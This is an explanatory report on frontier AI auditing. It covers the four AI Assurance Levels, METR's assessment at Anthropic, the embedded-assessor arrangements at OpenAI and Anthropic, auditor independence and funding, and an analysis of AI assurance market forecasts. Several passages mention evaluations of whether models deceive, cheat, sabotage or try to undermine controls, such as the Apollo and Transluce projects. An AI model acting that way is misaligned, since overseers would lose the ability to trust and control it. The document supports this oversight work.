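*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four AI Assurance Levels for grading how much confidence an audit can give. Its lead author, Miles Brundage, works at the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a founding member of the AI Evaluator Forum, through which assessment organisations agree on shared standards. The paper's many other authors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, who would probably get more work if developers adopted the scale. That is a reason to read its case for more auditing with some care, but the scale is useful to sceptics because it lists what the auditor still takes on trust at each level.

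| Level | Scope and duration | Access | What the auditor still takes on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | One system, for a few weeks or a small number of months | Black-box access to several versions, with filters on or off; the model's reasoning; a few internal documents and interviews | Most of what the company says |
| 2, moderate | One or more systems and the company's wider practices, for months at least | Grey-box access; samples of logs; records of computing use; full safety cases; interviews across several teams | That the samples are representative and the company isn't actively deceiving the auditor |
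| 3, high | The whole company, for several years | White-box access to all models; any process or decision; continuous monitoring | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent |
| 4, very high | The whole company and its hardware, continuously | Tamper-evident logs, inspection of chips, unannounced visits and several independent teams | That nobody has found a completely new way to cheat or an unknown flaw in well-studied cryptography |

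The level measures confidence in the auditor's conclusion, not how safe the company is, so an auditor could reach level 3 and conclude that the safeguards are terrible.

A level 1 auditor might report that three weeks of testing produced no evidence that a system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. At level 2, the auditor could say that it had repeated the company's own tests and confirmed that staff followed the release procedure. At level 3, it could add that no undisclosed training run had exceeded an agreed size. Level 4 is for conclusions that must hold even if a powerful organisation is trying to cheat, as when checking an agreement between the United States and China.

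Brundage and colleagues estimate, with very high uncertainty, that a level 1 audit costs $300,000 to $600,000 and a level 2 audit $1 million or more. Levels 3 and 4 could cost several million dollars a year. A hospital that buys a tool for discharge letters won't commission any of these audits for the underlying model, but it can ask the supplier whether somebody else has, and at what level.

The higher levels cover the whole company because an auditor's correct conclusion about one system may not hold for the rest of the company. A developer may sell a well-protected chatbot while using a more capable model internally with fewer restrictions. It may also relax a filter the week after the audit, or secure its public service but not the servers that hold the model's weights.

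In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues called level 1 the peak of current practice, because even evaluators with more than public access usually examined particular models just once. They considered METR's review of an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by its models one of the first audits to reach level 1. They recommended level 1 as the minimum for all leading developers and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced, and expected level 2 to become feasible by mid-2026.

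Levels 3 and 4 are much harder because the auditor has to know that nothing important is missing. An employee could switch off a safety feature in seconds or carry the weights out of the building on a memory stick. Hidden training runs should be easier to spot because they need a lot of hardware, but the records of how that hardware is used would have to be very thorough. Suppose a company has 100,000 chips, and its records explain 98% of their use over 90 days. The unexplained 2% is 180,000 chip-days, enough to run 6,000 chips for a month.

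The evidence that would reassure an auditor is often what the company most wants to protect. Zero-knowledge proofs partly solve this by letting a company prove a statement about its data without revealing the data, but they still take too much computing power to be practical at scale. Finally, a conclusion at these levels has to stay true from day to day, so the auditor needs automatic warnings of changes. In January, Brundage and colleagues thought that level 3 might be ready in early 2027 and level 4 late that year, if serious investment began soon. Until then, a company that offers "high assurance" about its whole operation is probably promising more than anyone can deliver.

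### Where METR's assessment of Anthropic falls

METR's assessment of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research is a good case for trying the scale. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. The work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff for eleven weeks, or roughly half a person-year. They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and the use of AI.

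This looks like level 2 in its access, because METR saw records from across the company, talked to staff and reached its own estimate. Its scope falls short of that level. METR asked how fast Anthropic's models are improving and why, and did not set out to establish whether the models are safe or their weights secure.

METR also depended on Anthropic's measurements. Its main estimate, that scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, uses Anthropic's own version of a public index of AI capabilities. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. A level 2 auditor would normally repeat a sample of the company's tests to help settle this. Overall, the assessment probably belongs between levels 1 and 2.

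Anthropic heavily redacted METR's evidence, saying the material could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose the redactions and published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers can therefore see where the argument has gaps, but can't fill them.

Liam Byrne, chair of a British parliamentary committee, wrote to Anthropic in November to ask about the redactions. White (2026), Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, declined to give the committee the full report or the missing information, and accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". Legislators who want to act on the finding have to trust METR's judgement, so METR's independence matters a good deal.

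### The embedded assessors of autumn 2026

An embedded assessor works inside the company for weeks or months with access to some of its internal systems. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to such an arrangement and compared it to regulators' practice of placing supervisors in banks. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same "employee level" access.

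Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had begun work. A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced arrangements with four organisations. The terms differ considerably.

| Assessor | Scope | Right to publish | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six staff with employee-like access, assessing risks from the company's models and practices | Its own findings, with no company veto | Anthropic can require narrow redactions |
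| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months, studying whether models try to undermine controls and whether OpenAI would notice | Two reports | Redaction of confidential information; limits on using what staff say |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run so far; a study of its monitoring may follow | Its own findings | OpenAI's general terms |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks on OpenAI's own tests for deception, manipulation and cheating | A report under its editorial control | Redaction; no results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
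| Goodfire at OpenAI | Models' internal activity during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers | Findings as the work goes on | OpenAI's general terms |

Under its general terms, OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask any of the four to delay publication. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that METR published its first assessment at Anthropic a week after its staff finished on site, and that Anthropic has no veto. Anthropic's other evaluators, which include SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, have less access and more limited rights to publish.

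NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) points out that OpenAI's programme is narrower than Altman promised. The assessors agree, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes its access as "not comparable" to an employee's. Transluce can ask to see more, but OpenAI decides whether to allow it, and the final report will list the requests OpenAI refused. The two organisations plan a broader assessment in early 2027.

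Transluce will test at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but can't publish the results. The restriction is serious because internal models may be more capable than those on sale and have fewer safeguards. If Transluce found deception in the internal model and none in the released ones, the public report could include only the second finding. The full report will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which could act on it, but customers wouldn't know whether the report gave the committee reason to act.

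An unusual rule bars Apollo Research from publishing what an OpenAI employee says in an interview unless the company formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it by other means. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the terms, which let Apollo report that OpenAI declined to confirm something and explain how that limits its conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from an employee's mistake, but it also gives the company some control over the evidence most likely to embarrass it.

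OpenAI may not ask Apollo to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats Apollo's right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work as essential. METR and Transluce have similar rights. These rights probably help readers more than a general promise of "independent publication", because an assessor can publish a truthful report that omits the decisive fact. An assessor that is allowed to say something important is missing can at least warn readers to be cautious.

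Goodfire's project is closer to consultancy. Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, who will use the findings to make their models safer. The work could be valuable, but it gives outsiders only weak evidence about whether to trust OpenAI.

### Who pays and who chooses

METR took no payment from Anthropic but had free use of its models for the work. Transluce isn't taking payment from OpenAI either, although OpenAI covers computing costs and provides devices and desks. Anthropic does pay Accenture for its embedded evaluators. Stanciuc (2026) notes in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic itself said pooled or government funding would be better.

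An assessor that refuses a fee still needs the developer's goodwill. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, answers "No", partly because Anthropic can withdraw any authority METR has over it. Gyges also thinks METR has too few people for the job, and quotes its disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies. METR works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with ties like these might have to step aside.

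METR's assessment, published after Gyges wrote, shows that METR can report a worrying trend and say openly that its host removed the evidence. That counts in METR's favour, but Anthropic broadly agreed with the conclusions, and Amodei had already called for the industry to slow down. A harder test would be a finding that Anthropic disputed and that threatened a profitable release. The objection about authority still stands, because METR can inform the public about Anthropic but can't make it do anything.

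Financial auditing has a long record of trouble from companies hiring their own auditors. Brundage and colleagues cite the collapses of Enron, an American energy company, and Wirecard, a German payments firm, as warnings about auditors who get most of their revenue from a few large clients. An office can also depend heavily on one client even when the firm as a whole does not. In 2000 Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $52 million, roughly half of it for work other than auditing. The total was less than 1% of Andersen's worldwide revenue, but it mattered a great deal to the office that handled the account. A buyer should therefore ask how much both the firm and the team doing the work depend on the client, and whether the firm sells the client anything else.

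After Enron, American law tightened the rules on auditors' independence and created a body to oversee them, but conflicts of interest persisted. The public also still tends to think that an audit guarantees the absence of fraud, although auditors promise less than that. Accountants call this the "expectations gap", and AI auditors will face it too if customers take a level 1 report as proof that a company is safe.

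In other fields, a firm's independence may be considered at risk if one client provides more than 10% or 15% of its fees. An assessor that worked only for leading AI developers, each paying the same, would need at least seven clients to keep each below 15%, and ten to keep each at 10%. There may be too few leading developers to give every assessor that many clients. Brundage and colleagues accept that the limit for AI may have to be higher, though an assessor could also take on other clients.

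The choice of assessor can matter as much as the money. Suppose a developer ought to fail an audit, but each of three firms has an independent 20% chance of passing it by mistake. If the developer can approach all three and publish only the best result, its chance of getting a pass is 1 − 0.8³, or 49%, even though every firm could be honest. Standard contract terms make it harder to shop around for a pass because no firm can offer an easier deal, and a public list of every assessor that started work would reveal which reports were never published. The developer may also influence who does the work. For example, OpenAI has to approve the individual Transluce staff and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest.

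People also move between developing AI and assessing it. An assessor who hopes to join the developer next year has a reason to be lenient, and one who left it last year may be judging their own work or that of friends. The usual remedy is a cooling-off period in both directions. A long one might exclude most qualified candidates because few people understand these systems, so Brundage and colleagues suggest letting recent employees do narrow technical tasks under someone else's direction. They would also bar lead auditors from directly owning shares in the company and require the rest of the team to disclose any shares they own.

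Several other ways of paying are possible, and all have weaknesses.

- Insurers could pay, since they lose money if they misjudge a risk. But an insurer's loss stops at the limit of the policy, so it has little reason to study a catastrophe that would cost far more.
- Large customers could pay, especially in regulated sectors such as health. Each would be tempted to wait for another to commission the audit.
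- A regulator could collect the money and pay the auditor from a common pool. It would then need the expertise to choose well, and protection from political pressure.
- The industry could pay a levy to an independent body. A levy of 0.05% on a developer with $10 billion in yearly revenue would raise $5 million, or enough for about five level 2 audits at the rough price given above.

Brundage and colleagues don't recommend any one of these, because there is little evidence on how well they work. At level 3 they would require funding from a source other than the audited company. A pool or levy seems the most promising for severe risks, but only if the developer also loses the power to choose the auditor. Otherwise, an auditor that wants the next contract still has to please the developer.

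### When a finding expires, and what to look for in a report

An accurate conclusion about an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks. A company's security and decision-making change slowly, so an assessor might review them once or twice a year. A new model, a large training run or a serious incident calls for a fresh review whenever it happens. A product on sale can behave differently after any update, and only continuous automated checks will catch that. There is no agreement yet on how large a change should invalidate an earlier result.

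METR's reports offer two useful models. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, gives the exact period it covers, 16 February to 16 March, and states that, except where noted, the companies removed nothing important to its conclusions. When METR (2026) reviewed part of Anthropic's February risk report, it promised a further review if changes in the public version materially affected its opinion. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists the private evidence behind it, including five passages missing from the public version and answers to more than two dozen questions.

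The AI Evaluator Forum's standard, AEF-1, covers much of what a reader needs to know about an assessor's work, including who the assessor was, what access it had and any limits on publication. A report that omits several of the following points may still be correct, but it is not enough on its own to support an important decision.

1. **The conclusion.** It should be specific enough to be wrong. "We found no evidence of serious risk" could follow from a careful search or from a brief one.
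2. **The system.** Look for the model version, the safeguards and tools in use, and anything the assessor left out, such as internal models.
3. **The access.** The assessor should say what it asked for, what the company refused, and which statements it took on trust. An assurance level is a helpful summary if the details support it.
4. **The method.** Another assessor with the same access should be able to repeat the main steps.
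5. **The relationship.** Find out who paid, who chose the assessor, what else it sells to the company, and whether an earlier assessor left without publishing.
6. **The redactions.** The assessor should say whether the missing material affected its conclusions, and who has read the full version.
7. **The expiry.** The report should give the dates of the work, a date for the next review, and the changes, such as a new model version or weaker safeguards, that would end its validity sooner. If it gives no expiry, check what the company has changed since the testing ended, and treat the result as out of date if the company won't say.

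## Building a market projection

Forecasters have very little historical data on AI assurance spending. DSIT describes its 2024 report as the first survey of the British market. Forecasters therefore use other data, and a single doubtful input can make their estimate several times larger.

British policy papers often cite three forecasts: £6.53 billion and £18.8 billion for Britain in 2035, and $276 billion for the world in 2030. *Growing the UK's AI Assurance Market in Defence and Security* (Karner, Knack and colleagues, 2026) gives the $276 billion and the £18.8 billion in consecutive sentences. These two figures cover different products, years and kinds of money, so the second is not Britain's share of the first, though a reader could easily take it that way.

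### Revenue, value added and compound growth

Revenue is what customers pay a firm. Gross value added (GVA) is the value of what the firm produces, less the goods and services it buys from others. Suppose a bank pays an assurance firm £100,000 to test a chatbot, and the firm pays a smaller one £40,000 to do the red-teaming. Their combined revenue is £140,000, which counts the £40,000 twice. If neither firm buys anything else, their combined GVA is £100,000, the amount the bank paid.

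Gross value added (GVA) is the better measure of what a sector adds to the economy, while revenue is more useful to a firm that wants to know how much it could sell. Converting one into the other is risky because the ratio between them can change quickly. The UK government's *Artificial intelligence sector study* put British companies' revenue from AI at £10.6 billion and their GVA at £3.7 billion, or 35% of revenue. *Artificial Intelligence sector study 2023* found that over the next year revenue rose by £3.6 billion and GVA by £2.1 billion, which raised the share to 41%. Mistaking GVA for revenue would have understated sales by more than half in either year.

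Forecasters usually express growth as a compound annual rate, the constant yearly growth that would carry a starting figure to an end figure:

annual growth = (end value / starting value)^(1 / number of years) − 1

The compound rate depends only on the two end points. A market that doubles two years running has a compound rate of 100%, and so does one that stays flat for a year and then quadruples. Growth usually varies from year to year. Gartner (2026), for example, expects the market for securing AI to grow 68.7% in 2027, and its figure for 2028 implies growth of about 60%.

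Small differences in the growth rate have a large effect on market size over a long period. After 11 years, a market growing at 20% a year is 7.4 times its original size, and one growing at 30% is 17.9 times.

### Four ways to estimate a market

The most direct method is to count the suppliers and estimate what each one earns from assurance.

market size = number of suppliers × average revenue × share of that revenue from assurance

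Analysts use software to find the suppliers. Frontier Economics' *What do we know about the data assurance market in the UK?* describes a search through the descriptions that more than two million British businesses give of their own services. DSIT's *AI and software cyber security market analysis* (2025) also relied on automated analysis of websites and called its methodology "experimental". Companies write their websites to win customers, so these searches may count a firm that mentions "responsible AI" but sells no assurance.

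The last term in the formula, the share of a firm's revenue that comes from AI assurance, is harder to estimate. It is close to 100% for a specialist, but a large consultancy may not know its own figure. A consultancy with £1 billion in revenue adds £10 million to the market if the share is 1% and £30 million if it is 3%, and an outsider would struggle to tell which is right.

A forecaster can avoid counting firms by starting from what companies spend on AI.

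market size = spending on AI × share that goes to assurance

ISE Magazine's *New Report Projects $8 Billion Opportunity for AI Systems Security by 2030* puts the market for securing AI systems at nearly $8 billion in a year when businesses could spend $400 billion on AI, a ratio of about 2%. British AI companies earned roughly £23.9 billion in 2024, according to the UK government's *Artificial Intelligence sector study 2024*, and 2% of that is about £480 million.

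This calculation contains an error, because the £23.9 billion is what British AI companies sell, including exports, rather than what British buyers spend. Projecting it forward is less reliable still, because the result depends heavily on the growth rate. AI revenue rose by 34% in 2023 and by about 68% in 2024, but diversified companies accounted for 96% of the 2024 increase, and the revenue of dedicated AI companies grew by only 9%. If AI revenue grew by 9% a year, a 2% share would be £1.2 billion in 2035. At 34%, it would be £12 billion. At 68%, total AI revenue would exceed £7 trillion, more than the British economy produces in a year.

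The share needn't stay constant either. If a company's staff use the same chatbot twice as much, its AI bill may double, but it doesn't have to test the chatbot twice. If the company replaces the chatbot with an agent that can move money, it may need far more testing for the same AI bill.

Another approach is to borrow a ratio or a growth path from an older market that looks similar.

market size = size of the AI market × (assurance spending / market size) in the older market

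Cybersecurity is the industry usually chosen for comparison. An earlier independent report for the UK government noted that Britain's cybersecurity industry employed 43,000 full-time workers and contributed nearly £4 billion to the economy in 2019, and suggested that AI assurance could also become a significant industry. AI assurance would have to grow by about 13% a year to go from £1.01 billion in 2024 to £4 billion in 2035.

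Forecasters who borrow in this way often compare a part of one market with the whole of another. The ministerial foreword to DSIT's 2024 report values Britain's "mature assurance ecosystem for cyber security" at nearly £4 billion. This appears to be the figure that the earlier report gave for the entire cybersecurity industry, of which testing and certification can be only a part.

Buyers in the two markets may also have different reasons to spend. A company that suffers a cyberattack bears much of the cost itself, but a biased hiring tool mostly harms the applicants, so the employer has less reason to pay for a test unless a law or a customer requires one.

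Finally, a forecaster can assume that the market will go on growing as it has.

future size = present size × (1 + annual growth)^(number of years)

A market projection needs only three inputs, but one of them, the past growth rate, is hard to measure in a young market. DSIT compares the 84 specialist firms it found with the 17 found by a government study two years earlier. That is growth of more than 120% a year, but the two studies may have searched differently, so some or all of the increase could come from better searching. Estimating growth from the old accounts of today's suppliers is also unreliable. Firms that have since closed would be missing from the early years, so the market would seem to have started smaller and grown faster than it did.

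### How the British estimate fits together

DSIT commissioned the consultancy Frontier Economics to measure the British market and published the economic assessment as an annex to its 2024 report. The estimate is based on counting suppliers.

| Type of supplier | Firms | Share of all firms |
|---|---|---|
| Specialist AI assurance companies | 84 | 16% |
| AI developers | 225 | 43% |
| Diversified firms | 182 | 35% |
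| In-house adopters | 33 | 6% |
| Total | 524 | 100% |

Together these firms employ 12,572 people on AI assurance and have an estimated GVA of £1.01 billion, or about £80,000 per worker. The specialists account for £0.36 billion of the GVA and the other firms for £0.65 billion.

The specialists therefore average about £4.3 million each. DSIT describes most of them as very small, small or medium-sized businesses, yet at £80,000 per worker a firm would need more than 50 staff to produce that much. A few larger firms probably account for much of the total, so wrongly omitting or including one of them could change it more than missing a dozen start-ups.

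Adding more consultancies to the list would hardly change the result. DSIT puts 96% of the workforce in specialist firms and AI developers, so the 215 diversified firms and in-house adopters together have only about 500 assurance workers, or two or three each. The important judgement is how much of the developers' work to count, because the same pre-release testing by an engineer could be classed as AI assurance or ordinary product development.

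If the analysts had counted only half as much of the work at the non-specialist firms, they would have estimated the market at about £0.69 billion instead of £1.01 billion, using the same list of firms. At the growth rate behind the £6.53 billion forecast, the market would then reach £4.4 billion in 2035.

The number of firms also depends on the definition. The UK government's 2025 roadmap gives two figures, 161 "UK-based assurance firms" and, elsewhere, more than 524 companies operating in the market. It cites the same research for both and doesn't explain the difference. The smaller number may leave out companies with headquarters abroad.

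The year of the £1.01 billion figure is also a little uncertain. The roadmap dates it to 2024, but Contracts Finder (2023), the government's register of contracts, lists a £159,725 award to Frontier Economics for what appears to be this study, with work running from November 2023 to March 2024, so much of the underlying company data probably describes 2023 or earlier.

### The gap between sales and possible demand

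DSIT also reports a gap of £1.08 billion to £5.05 billion between the market's current revenue and what buyers might spend. The main report gives neither the revenue nor the possible spending. If GVA were 35% to 41% of revenue, as in the wider AI sector, revenue would be roughly £2.5 billion to £2.9 billion and possible spending roughly £3.6 billion to £7.9 billion. Those figures may be too high, because assurance firms mostly sell their employees' time and so probably keep more of their revenue as GVA than companies that buy a lot of computing power.

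Adding the gap to the present market does not support the £6.53 billion forecast for 2035, even though the gap's upper end gives a similar total (£1.01 billion + £5.05 billion = £6.06 billion). The sum mixes GVA with turnover, and the gap concerns what buyers might spend now, not in 2035.

"Possible" demand also includes organisations that may not know what they would be buying. In DSIT's survey of business leaders, 94% were familiar with performance testing, 62% with bias audits and 35% with red-teaming. Those unfamiliar with a service might buy it once somebody explained it and its price, or they might decide they did not need it. Forecasters have no sales data to show how many would buy.

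### Two forecasts for 2035

Frontier Economics' *Unlocking the growth potential of the UK’s AI assurance market* explains that the £6.53 billion comes from extending the growth of the previous five years. The roadmap's figure of "over £18.8 billion" came ten months later. Both are GVA and both start from £1.01 billion in 2024, so the growth rates they imply are easy to compare:

(6.53 / 1.01)^(1/11) − 1 = 18.5% a year

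(18.8 / 1.01)^(1/11) − 1 = 30.5% a year

If the £1.01 billion really describes 2023, the forecasts have 12 years to come true and the rates fall to 16.8% and 27.6%.

The lower forecast assumes that the market will keep growing at its recent rate until 2035, which is a strong assumption because the last five years included the arrival of ChatGPT. Projecting that rate of 18.5% a year backwards gives a British AI assurance market of about £0.43 billion in 2019. Changing the growth rate by five percentage points gives a 2035 market of £4.1 billion at 13.5% a year or £10.3 billion at 23.5%.

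The £6.53 billion projection for 2035 does not assume that the government will fix the market's problems. Frontier Economics identifies four: buyers can't easily judge quality, people who don't pay for assurance share its benefits, the future of AI is uncertain, and firms fail to coordinate. It expects the market to reach £6.53 billion even if many of these problems persist. The body of DSIT's report is consistent with this, but the minister's foreword gives a different impression by stating that the market "could move beyond £6.53bn by 2035 if action is taken".

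The foreword could mean that action is necessary only to get beyond £6.53 billion, which would be consistent with the body, but most people won't read it that way. techUK (2024), a trade body for technology companies, told its members that the market could grow to over £6.5 billion "if market barriers are addressed". The difference matters for judging policy because, according to the body, the British market will reach roughly £6.53 billion if current trends continue. A programme to support assurance can then be credited only with growth above that.

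The roadmap's higher forecast of £18.8 billion depends on removing "barriers to widespread AI adoption", which are obstacles to using AI rather than to buying assurance. DSIT had argued in 2024 that assurance is a "derivative product", so demand for it should grow as more AI is used. This is presumably the reasoning behind the forecast, but the roadmap shows no calculation.

The higher figure is 2.9 times the lower one. Adoption alone would explain the difference if British organisations used 2.9 times as much AI in 2035 as the lower forecast assumes and spent the same amount on assurance for each unit of AI. They could also use twice as much AI and spend 44% more on each unit. These two explanations would need quite different evidence, and the roadmap doesn't specify which it assumes.

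Removing barriers takes time, which makes the higher forecast harder to reach. If the market grew by 18.5% a year until 2027, it would then be worth about £1.7 billion and would have to grow by 35% a year for the next eight years to reach £18.8 billion.

The wording has also shifted. A ministerial statement, DSIT's *Roadmap to trusted third-party AI assurance*, puts the market at "as much as" £18.8 billion, which makes the figure a ceiling, while the roadmap itself uses "over". By June 2026, Wired-GOV's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* put the forecast at nearly £19 billion "if the right conditions are created". That condition makes the forecast untestable, because its supporters could attribute any shortfall to the conditions not having been right.

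Early results won't settle which growth path is right, because the two are only about £0.6 billion apart in 2027, at £1.7 billion and £2.2 billion. Counting more or less of the developers' work could move the estimate by more than half that gap.

### Juniper's world forecast

In 2024 Juniper Ventures, which DNV describes as an investment firm that invests only in AI assurance, forecast that the global market for "AI assurance technology" would grow from $1.6 billion in 2023 to $276 billion in 2030. The forecast has circulated widely, and DSIT's report links to Juniper's website when it mentions a future "multi-billion-dollar industry".

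*Assuring growth* (Kraprayoon and Anderson-Samways, 2024), a briefing for the Social Market Foundation, a British think tank, uses Juniper's definition of the market, which has five categories. Most of these go well beyond testing and auditing.

| Category | Examples in *Assuring growth* | Would a buyer of an ordinary assessment recognise it? |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment technologies | AI systems that help with alignment research; mathematical guarantees of safety | Rarely; this is mostly work on building the model |
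| Security for AI systems | Tamper-proof enclosures for chips; firewalls that check a model's inputs and outputs | Partly; an assessor may test these but doesn't supply them |
| Auditing tools | Bias tests, red-teaming, compliance audits, tools for examining a model's workings | Yes |
| Risk-management tools | Incident-response software; controlled access to a model's weights | Mostly |
| Digital authentication | Watermarks for AI-generated content; identity tags for AI agents | Rarely |

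Some of these products are already on sale, but Kraprayoon and Anderson-Samways write that the technologies "do not yet exist at scale", unlike the techniques in the UK government's portfolio, which organisations already use. The $276 billion projection therefore depends on engineers getting several immature technologies to work, companies turning them into products, and customers wanting them. It also depends on those products being sold, because if AI developers do most alignment research themselves, they may spend heavily on it without adding anything to the market.

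The implied growth rate is

(276 / 1.6)^(1/7) − 1 = 109% a year

At a constant growth rate, the market would have to more than double every year for seven years to get from Juniper's first figure to its last. The yearly figures below are calculated from those two end points and are not Juniper's own.

| Year | Market at constant growth |
|---|---|
| 2023 | $1.6 billion |
| 2024 | $3.3 billion |
| 2025 | $7.0 billion |
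| 2026 | $14.5 billion |
| 2027 | $30 billion |
| 2028 | $63 billion |
| 2029 | $132 billion |
| 2030 | $276 billion |

More than half of the projected growth comes in the final year, so if all of the growth happens a year later, the forecast for 2030 falls to $132 billion. If growth averages 60% a year, which is still very fast, the market reaches only $43 billion.

Kraprayoon and Anderson-Samways repeat Juniper's totals without the inputs behind them, but a reader can still estimate how much AI spending such a market would require. If customers put 10% of their AI budgets into assurance technology, they would have to spend about $2.8 trillion on AI in 2030. DSIT cites an estimate of $184 billion for the world's AI industry in 2024, so AI spending would have to rise fifteenfold in six years. If customers put in 2%, the share in the AI security example, they would have to spend nearly $14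 trillion on AI, though security is only one of Juniper's five categories.

Weak demand also makes the forecast harder to meet. *Assuring growth* lists weak current demand among the reasons firms hesitate to develop these technologies, and bases its case for government support partly on that hesitation. A market can start with weak demand and still grow very fast, as the chatbot market did. But demand would have to pick up early to meet the forecast, because each year of slow growth raises the growth rate required for the rest of the decade.

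### From a world total to a British share

To estimate what Britain could earn, Kraprayoon and Anderson-Samways multiplied Juniper's forecast by the country's share of the world cybersecurity market in 2022, which they put at around 8.5%:

$276 billion × 0.085 = $23.5 billion

They project almost $24 billion (£18 billion) in annual revenue for British companies by 2030. They say the exact return is difficult to predict and think Britain could win a significantly larger share.

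Britain's figure is a share of the world total, so any error in the total carries over to it. If the growth Juniper projects comes a year late, Britain's figure drops to about $11 billion, even if the 8.5% share is exactly right. The share is also uncertain. It comes from dividing the revenue of Britain's cybersecurity sector by a figure for the world market, and it is wrong if the two figures define cybersecurity differently.

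The British total also depends on using cybersecurity to estimate Britain's share of the market. In 2024, Britain's AI companies had revenue equal to about 17% of the $184 billion that DSIT cites for the whole world. Using that share instead would raise the British total to more than $45 billion. The AI share is about as easy to defend as the cybersecurity share but no more reliable, because its two figures also come from different studies. At a 5% share, the British total would be $14 billion.

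The starting figures show that the British and world forecasts can't describe the same market. An 8.5% share of Juniper's $1.6 billion is about $140 million. Frontier Economics estimates £1.01 billion, or roughly $1.3 billion, for Britain alone, and that is GVA, so revenue would be higher. Britain would then have at least four-fifths of Juniper's world market, even though Juniper's definition covers far more kinds of product. Frontier Economics probably counted a great deal of consulting and in-house work that Juniper left out.

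The Social Market Foundation's £18 billion is revenue in 2030, while the government's £18.8 billion is GVA in 2035, so the similarity between the figures is a coincidence and does not show that the two estimates agree. At the AI sector's ratios of GVA to revenue, £18 billion in revenue would be about £6.3 billion to £7.4 billion in GVA.

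## Checking a market projection

Few forecasters publish their workings, but a reader can compare a forecast with other forecasts, with the larger market it belongs to, and with money that buyers have already spent. These comparisons can show that two figures describe different products, or that a figure depends on something very unusual happening, but they can't show which forecast will come true.

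### The main forecasts side by side

Gartner's *Global AI Regulations Fuel Billion-Dollar Market for AI Governance Platforms* (2026) gives the smallest of the main global forecasts. A governance platform is software that lists a company's AI systems, enforces the company's rules while the systems run and collects evidence for regulators. Forrester's *AI Governance Software Spend Will See 30% CAGR From 2024 To 2030* covers all ready-made software for governing AI. Grand View Research's *AI Trust, Risk And Security Management Market Size, Share & Trends Analysis* uses a category that the industry shortens to "AI TRiSM". Juniper's forecast for AI assurance technology is by far the largest. Kraprayoon and Anderson-Samways used it to estimate what Britain could earn.

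| Forecaster | Market | Forecast | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gartner, February 2026 | AI governance platforms | $492 million in 2026; over $1 billion by 2030 | Specialised software for overseeing AI and complying with rules |
| Gartner, August 2026 | Securing AI | $2.8 billion in 2026; $4.8 billion in 2027 | Application security, control of staff's AI use, governance platforms, gateways and "other" |
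| Grand View Research | AI TRiSM | $7.44 billion in 2030 | Tools that explain outputs, manage models, spot odd data, protect data and secure applications; related services |
| Forrester | AI governance software | $15.8 billion in 2030 | Off-the-shelf software only |
| Juniper | AI assurance technology | $276 billion in 2030 | Software, hardware and services for alignment, security, auditing, risk management and authentication |

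### How far definitions explain the spread

Forecasters who use the same category agree fairly well. Grand View Research expects AI TRiSM sales of $7.44 billion in 2030, and GII Korea's *Global Artificial Intelligence Trust, Risk and Security Management Market* gives $7.7 billion. SecurityWorldMarket's *Market for securing AI set to balloon to $11.61 billion by 2031* reports a forecast by the research firm MarketsandMarkets. The forecast's annual growth rate of 30.3% implies about $8.9 billion in 2030. The highest of these figures is 20% above the lowest, while Juniper's forecast is up to 276 times Gartner's for governance platforms.

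The agreement on AI TRiSM doesn't make the forecasts right, since the firms may have relied on the same data. The forecasts also differ on growth. GlobeNewswire's *AI Trust, Risk and Security Management Trends Analysis and Growth Forecasts, 2025-2030* (2025) reports Grand View's figure of $2.34 billion for 2024, which reaches about $3.4 billion in 2026 at 21.6% a year from 2025. MarketsandMarkets starts lower, at $3.09 billion in 2026, and ends higher. The two forecasts happen to be close in 2030 and would move further apart every year after that if the growth rates continued.

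Market forecasts with similar names can cover very different products. With growth of 30% a year, Forrester's market for AI governance software would be about $5.5 billion in 2026, 11 times Gartner's February figure for governance platforms that year. Gartner's figure covers specialised platforms. Forrester probably counts much of the software for models, data, privacy and cybersecurity, which it expects to merge into a single product.

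Even one firm's estimates for the same year can differ. In February, Gartner estimated 2026 spending on AI governance at $492 million, but in August it estimated spending on governance platforms at $275 million, 44% less. Gartner may have lowered its estimate, or the August figure may leave out platforms that companies buy for reasons other than security. The August table also lists $1.37 billion of its $2.84 billion total as "other", so outsiders don't know what makes up nearly half of the market.

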